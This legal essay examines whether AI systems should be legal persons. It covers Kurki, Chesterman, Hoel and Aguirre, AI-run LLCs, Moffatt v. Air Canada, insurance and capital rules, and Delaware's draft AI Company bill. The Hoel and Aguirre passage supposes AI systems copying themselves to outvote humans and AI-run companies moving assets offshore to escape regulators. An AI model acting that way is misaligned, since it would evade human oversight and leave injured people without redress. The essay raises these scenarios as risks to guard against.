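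### One right at a time

Turner holds the bundle view, as do Leibo and colleagues. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki gives a more detailed version in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), but takes no side on whether AI systems should be legal persons. Kurki treats whether an AI system is valuable in itself, whether a court could hold it responsible, and whether it could trade as separate questions, with different rights and duties relevant to each.

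Kurki holds that something can have a legal right without being a legal person. Suppose people come to believe that household robots feel pain, and a legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act against cruelty to them. If the robots mattered in themselves, they would then have rights, as animals do, but people could still own them, and Kurki doubts that they would be legal persons. Kurki's view would let Bryson and colleagues satisfy a modest moral claim without creating a legal person, and avoid step 6 of Jowitt's argument. But they would have to give up Smith's definition, on which having any right is enough to make something a legal person.

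Kurki also describes a legal person that has duties but no rights. The historical example is slaves in the American South, whom courts held criminally responsible. An AI system in this position would own nothing, so it could not pay damages, but a court could have it disabled.

Kurki thinks the threat of being shut down could deter an AI system that had no feelings. A trading system, for example, might compare the expected profit from insider trading with the likely penalty. It would only need to recognise that it could not achieve its goals after being shut down. If so, a penalty can deter a system that lacks the aversion to isolation and loss of power on which Bryson's 2018 argument relied. The example assumes that the system pursues its goals consistently and takes the law into account.

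This kind of liability need not shield anyone, because Kurki would allow courts to hold programmers and owners responsible as well. But Bryson and colleagues can then ask what the AI system's own liability adds. If a trading system breaks the law, a court could order its owner to switch it off, and a legislature could make the owner pay. Duties for the AI system would matter mainly where the owner was missing, which is the problem Leibo and colleagues raise.

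Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also say that legal personhood is divisible, so it is odd that they reject all of it for AI. They were partly responding to the form of the European Parliament's proposal, which called for a new status rather than a list of rights. Their two main fears together also seem to cover any right or duty a robot could be given. Giving a robot a duty may relieve a human of that duty, and giving it a right may let it act against humans who then have no redress.

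Two fears, that legal personhood would let robots' owners escape their duties and that it would leave injured people without a remedy, do not justify refusing robots every legal right or duty. An owner who shares a duty with a robot is still bound by it, and a ban on cruelty to robots would not stop an injured person from claiming damages. Each proposed right or duty therefore needs to be considered separately.

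A legislature could instead make an AI system's rights and duties depend on how autonomous it is. It is not obvious whether a more autonomous system should have more rights or fewer. It has more in common with the humans who hold rights, but it is also harder for humans to control, and by Bryson and colleagues' reasoning that is a ground for giving it fewer rights.

### The same conclusion for other reasons

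Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, takes the position closest to the 2017 article's in *From Slaves to Synths?*, and cites the article in support. The chapter draws on work he first published in 2020. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Like Bryson and colleagues, he fears that people could use the new status to "hide behind synthetic fronts", and that holding a driverless car liable for a crash would be a mere formality if the car owned nothing.

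Chesterman also supports the argument's weakest premise, that the disadvantages of legal personhood for AI outweigh the benefits. AI systems already make contracts on behalf of humans and companies, though this is supposed to be one of the benefits of personhood. Laws such as the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act make those contracts valid without treating the software as a person. If the software makes a mistake, its user is bound by it, much as a writer is bound by a slip of the pen. If AI systems can make contracts without legal personhood, a legislature gives up less by refusing to grant it.

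Chesterman opposes legal personhood for AI only for now. He thinks that AI systems far more capable than humans might force lawyers to rethink what law is, and he does not claim to know in advance what they would conclude. Ruling out personhood permanently would require more evidence than anyone has. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system has yet become a legal person, so nobody has observed the effects.

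Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, reject legal personhood for AI more completely than Bryson, Diamantis and Grant do. They deny that machines are the kind of thing that can have rights or be refused them. Bryson and colleagues cannot say this, since they accept that a legislature could declare a machine a legal person. Birhane and colleagues also regard corporate rights as the closest precedent, and a bad one, because those rights have given capital too much influence over politics and weakened the rights of workers, consumers and voters. Bryson and colleagues are less critical of companies. If Birhane and colleagues are right, the reply that companies already carry the same risks does not justify legal personhood for robots.

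The most recent argument for refusal is Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026). Erik Hoel is at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. They hold that an entity deserves a human being's rights only if it has a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good or bad. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the right kind of consciousness, partly because frontier systems are more like swarms than individuals.

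Unlike Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, Hoel and Aguirre rest their case on consciousness. Hoel and Aguirre's argument would therefore fail for any future system that turned out to be conscious in the right way, so they recommend building networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This is much the same as Bryson and colleagues' advice not to build robots with moral rights.

Hoel and Aguirre's other argument does not depend on consciousness. They think almost any rights for AI systems would lead to more, until humans lost control. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) gives the extreme case, in which AI systems can vote and soon outvote everyone else by copying themselves. Hoel thinks a likelier beginning is a company run by an AI system, as a draft law in Delaware would allow. The AI system would in effect acquire all the rights companies have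 accumulated over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections.

This would explain why someone might refuse to grant AI even a harmless right, which the 2017 article does not explain. But it is a prediction, and the history of companies supports it only partly, since they have gained many rights over the centuries but still cannot vote. Hoel would answer that AI systems are easier to mistake for people than companies are, and can argue for their own rights.

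According to Markovic, at least four US states prohibit legal personhood for AI, but simply refusing personhood leaves a gap, because a company run by an AI system would still be an ordinary company. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of these companies registered in the Marshall Islands. In their scenario, a company pursued by a regulator moves its assets to the others and sets up new ones to hold them. Human managers who did this could go to prison, but an AI-run company could at worst be fined or dissolved.

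Hoel and Aguirre would therefore require every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and answers for what it does. They admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person.

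## Whether safeguards could prevent the abuse, and whether a grant could be undone

### Companies that software already controls

Refusing AI systems legal personhood would not remove the liability shield, because companies already provide one and software can already run a company. In a method described by Shawn Bayern, whom Turner cites, a person forms a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, do not have to pay its debts. The operating agreement, the LLC's internal rulebook, commits the company to act on a particular program's output. The person transfers money and property to the company and then withdraws as its only member. If the company continues to exist without members, the program controls a legal person that has no owner and can own things, make contracts and sue.

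The withdrawal is the doubtful step, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thinks an operating agreement can override this rule under the model statute that several states have adopted. Matthew Scherer, another American legal scholar, disagrees. A court might well agree with him, since the people who wrote these statutes were not thinking of ownerless software.

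But an owner who only wants a shield has no reason to withdraw. The owner can stay on as a member, let the program run the business and collect the profits. John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, think the law of several states does not clearly prevent this. One of them made the point in *Science* in 2023, as they recall in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC* (2026). An AI agent called Luna has already been making decisions about stock, prices and staff at a San Francisco shop since April 2026, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

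A firm that uses an AI system directly, rather than through a separate company, may find it hard to disown the system's mistakes. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that Moffatt could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website gave the correct policy, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable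 care to make it accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the sum was small. But if the law had made chatbots electronic persons responsible for their own statements, Air Canada would have had some basis for arguing that its chatbot was liable instead. Refusing AI legal personhood still lets firms use companies to limit their liability, but it stops them from getting similar protection without forming a company.

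### What capital and insurance rules can do

The usual proposal for making the shield tolerable is to require each AI entity to hold money or insurance. Suppose, for illustration, that a business has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000, so the expected harm is 50 a year. The owner might run it through one entity that holds 50, or split it among ten entities that hold 5 each. Assume that splitting doesn't change the total risk, and that only one entity is liable for any accident.

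| Arrangement (illustration) | Victims receive after an accident | Average yearly cost to the business |
|---|---|---|
| Owner fully liable | 1,000 | 50 |
| One entity holding 50 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Ten entities holding 5 each | 5 | 0.25 |
| Full compulsory insurance at a fair price | 1,000 | 50 |

The shield affects safety as well as compensation. Suppose a precaution that costs 20 a year would prevent the accident. A fully liable owner would buy it because it would save 50. The owner of the single entity would save only 2.5, and the owner of the ten would save 0.25, so neither would buy it.

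A minimum capital rule gives victims only limited protection. If the law required 50 in each of the ten entities, they would hold 500 between them, but a victim could reach only the 50 in the entity that caused the accident. Full insurance works better because it costs 50 however the owner divides the business. It also restores the owner's reason to take the precaution, provided that the insurer can check that it was taken and lowers the premium in return.

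Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, has modelled these problems in *Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), whose abstract appears in Solum's post *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Like Bryson, Zucca worries that owners could split their activities among many cheap entities, and finds that capital requirements applied to each entity would then become ineffective. Requiring each entity to hold a few units, such as delivery robots, would not help much, because most of the liability shield would remain.

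Zucca also identifies a problem for insurance, which works best when accidents are independent. In the illustration, an insurer that covered 1,000 such businesses would collect 50,000 a year and could expect about 50 accidents, costing 50,000 in total. But many AI entities run on the same underlying model, so one defect could make them all fail together. The insurer might then pay nothing in most years and owe 1,000,000 in one year out of twenty. The average annual cost would be the same, but the insurer would need far more money in reserve.

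A common rule in insurance regulation requires insurers to hold enough capital to stay solvent with 99.5 per cent probability. Zucca finds that such rules can provide almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures. This is because an insurer can meet the standard without holding any capital against a defect that strikes, for example, once in 300 years.

A model's developer can repair it, but the firms that use it usually cannot. Zucca concludes that developers would have to bear nearly all of the loss that those firms cannot pay, or the full harm from their models' defects if nobody can observe their safety work. By comparison, a lender that packages loans and sells them on in a securitisation must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk, though that rule has a different purpose. Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could still be compatible with proper care. For that, courts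 would have to add up liability across entities under common control, developers would have to pay for defects in their models and hold capital to do so, and regulators would have to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency.

This supports Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's argument more than their own evidence on veil-piercing does, because easy copying and shared defects are reasons to think that AI entities would be worse than ordinary companies. But it does not support their "never", since Zucca also describes the conditions under which limited liability would be acceptable.

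### Delaware's draft for companies that AI agents manage

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, is considering a law that would test some of this in a sandbox, a supervised trial in which regulators relax some rules. A 2025 joint resolution was a first step, but the sandbox still needs legislation, according to the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). A draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. Nobody had introduced it by 19 November, when Quinn described it as still a draft, and Spotlight Delaware expects it to reach the General Assembly in 2027.

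The bill would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent manages without routine human supervision. Each AIC has exactly one owner, either a human or a Delaware business entity (only entities could apply during the trial), and must wind up if it has none. The AIC is therefore not the ownerless synthetic person of the 2017 article. The draft gives legal form to the company, which owns property and owes debts.

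The definition of "person" includes the AI agent for some purposes, and the agent has a duty to follow the operating agreement. Under Smith's definition, anything with a legal duty is a legal person to that extent, so Bryson and colleagues might have to count the agent as one. This makes no difference to victims, because the agent has nothing to pay them with.

The owner does not have to pay the AIC's debts. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted, a court could not hold the owner liable merely because the AIC was the owner's agent or instrument. That looks stronger than the protection an ordinary company gives, since courts often hold owners liable because a company was their instrument. The owner would still be liable for using the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or for letting it do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.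 Other laws could also make owners liable for their own conduct, so a victim might sue an owner who had set up the AI carelessly.

In return, the owner must put in enough cash or near-cash to give the AIC adequate capital. The AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones, by a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash. It must also have enough capital for its particular business. The draft gives no figure for the minimum and leaves the Secretary of State to set it. Insurance is optional.

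It is unclear how much protection the owner would get. Owners must add money whenever an AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and a creditor may enforce that duty. Suppose the entity in the illustration that holds 50 is an AIC, and it causes the loss of 1,000. On a literal reading, the owner must make up the difference and so has very little protection. But another clause frees the owner from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would probably try to preserve that protection, since much of the draft would be pointless without it. The General Assembly ought to settle the matter before it passes anything, because these clauses determine who pays for a large accident.

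The draft deals with splitting only indirectly. An AIC cannot own another AIC. Applicants must also apply separately for each product they want to test, so the committee running the trial could turn down an owner who was obviously dividing up a risk. But no clause limits how many AICs one owner may have or combines their liabilities. The draft also doesn't make the developer of a shared model pay for its defects, beyond what existing law provides.

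### Contracting parties and strangers

A business that deals with an AIC would be fairly well protected. Before they interact, the AIC must disclose who its owner is, that the owner has a liability shield, that Delaware does not endorse the product, when the test will end and where to complain. The business can then walk away or, like the Tin Council's creditors, ask for a guarantee. During the trial, applicants may test their products only with counterparties, which the draft defines as entities and not individuals, so AICs could not sell to ordinary consumers.

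A stranger whom an AIC injures gets none of these warnings and could make little use of them anyway. Applicants must describe the risks to the public, but the committee has to check only that the plan protects counterparties if the test fails. If a test fails early, the owner must report what it has done to protect counterparties from harm, but the draft gives it no matching duty towards anyone else. An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, about an AIC that ran a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" but did not believe a company would do it. The committee could use its discretion to block such a company, as could any licensing rules it leaves in force.

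Strangers benefit from the capital rules, and they can sue the AIC. A creditor can also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that lacks adequate capital or breaks the law, but creditors recover nothing from the dissolution if the company has no assets. In an insolvency, the state's $1,000 annual tax would be paid before the victims' claims.

The rules on proof are more useful to them. A court must presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its training. It must also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. Without these presumptions, a claimant alleging fraud might have to show what a neural network knew. The agent must also document every action in a signed record, which is close to the logging that Bryson wants. But the presumptions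 apply to the agent and the AIC, not the owner. They make it easier to win a case against the company, without giving the company more money to pay damages.

### The dispute over the shield

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that companies' incentive to join would be the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. He compared the AIC to any LLC, which people form so that the owners are not automatically liable. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant predicted that protection from liability would be the attraction of legal personhood for AI. That appeal is not evidence of abuse, though, since people form honest companies for the same reason.

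Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that the AIC would help claimants by giving them a defined target for responsibility and damages. They think a ban would fail and push the activity offshore, beyond the reach of any court. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which also proposes companies that humans own and AI systems run, explains why claimants may need such a target. The user may be only vaguely aware of what an agent did, and someone still has to identify the AI system and developer involved.

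That is a real difficulty, but the AIC solves it mainly for operators who were already easy to find, since they are willing to apply to a state committee, name a contact person and appoint a registered agent. Leibo and colleagues worry about anonymous operators, who would not apply. And where the operator is known, claimants may already be able to sue a defendant with more money than an AIC, as Moffatt did in suing Air Canada.

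James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation in October 2026. The title of the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to potential harm and a lack of transparency. In a letter of 26 October to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that Congress might restrict state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer objects that putting an AI system in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions. Andrew Baker, a Berkeley law professor also cited by TechSpot, considers the liability shield too generous and not well justified.

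Owners would still be liable for fraud, willful violations and their own conduct. Comer's objection is much stronger for an ordinary accident in which the owner has done nothing wrong and the AIC runs out of money. Unless courts literally enforce the duty to add capital, the victim bears the rest of the loss and the owner keeps any profits already paid out.

### Whether Delaware could change its mind

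Bryson, Diamantis and Grant would have a stronger argument for permanent refusal if a mistaken grant of personhood were very hard to undo, but a grant under Delaware's Act would be easy to undo, at least in law. Each test must finish within 24 months, the trial ends 30 months after it starts, and the whole Act expires 36 months after enactment unless the General Assembly extends it. Officials can suspend or revoke an owner's participation immediately and order the AIC to dissolve, and owners cannot appeal to a court. Applicants must also swear that they can shut the agent down.

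The General Assembly would keep the power to amend or repeal the law for existing AICs. This matters because in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) the US Supreme Court treated a corporate charter as a contract that a state could not simply rewrite. Since then, states have often reserved this power in their company laws.

A test could still be running when the Act expires unless the committee stops taking applications early enough. Claims against a dissolved AIC can stay open for three years, and the draft has no clause on which rules would govern them after the Act expires.

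Undoing the grant politically could be harder. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi, Giovanni Sartor and Gunther Teubner argue that the debate over legal personhood for AI is path-dependent, meaning that existing legal theories and precedents shape which options lawyers take seriously. If so, even a temporary law might have lasting effects by making AI-run companies seem normal. But their argument does not show that a legislature could not repeal a grant.

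Vested interests are a more concrete worry. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has told the state's AI commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to that revenue. As Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez would also chair the committee that reports on the trial, and hopes to move the AIC into permanent law if the trial goes well. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the official who would run the plan wrote it with the founder of the firm building it. Patibanda-Sanchez and the founder of that firm, Norm Ai, wrote an article in *Fortune* together, but Zeberkiewicz drafted the bill. Norm Ai does lead the partnership that is developing the framework.

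The expiry date is a partial answer, because supporters would have to win a vote to keep the law, whereas opponents of an ordinary statute have to win one to repeal it. But by the time of that vote, the supporters might include every company that owned an AIC, and the public would have trouble judging the results for itself because the draft exempts many of the trial's records from disclosure.

The Delaware trial would provide little evidence about how to undo a grant to an ownerless AI system. When an AIC dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid goes to its owner. An ownerless system has nobody to take over its property, and it might keep running after it lost its legal status. If it had moral rights, taking away its legal rights could wrong it. The precautionary case for refusing a grant is therefore much stronger for ownerless systems than for anything in Delaware's draft.

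### State laws against AI personhood

Some states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. The Utah law also covers bodies of water, so it would exclude a river like the Whanganui.

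These laws stop a state court from deciding on its own that an AI system is a legal person. They would also block a local version of the European Parliament's electronic person, but the legislature could repeal them.

Bans on AI personhood do much less about companies that AI systems run. If a state's company law requires a manager to be a person, a ban may stop an AI system from holding the title, but a human owner can keep the title and do whatever the software recommends. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went further by proposing to bar AI systems from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers, but it too would leave an owner free to always take the software's advice.

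The bans also may not exclude a Delaware AIC, because the legal person is the company, not the agent. American states generally recognise companies from other states and apply the home state's law to determine whether the owners are liable. Delaware's liability shield could therefore protect the owner of an AIC that injured someone in Idaho, even though Idaho does not allow AI systems to be legal persons.

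A ban on AI personhood also does not make anyone compensate victims. A California law is more useful to them because it stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own.
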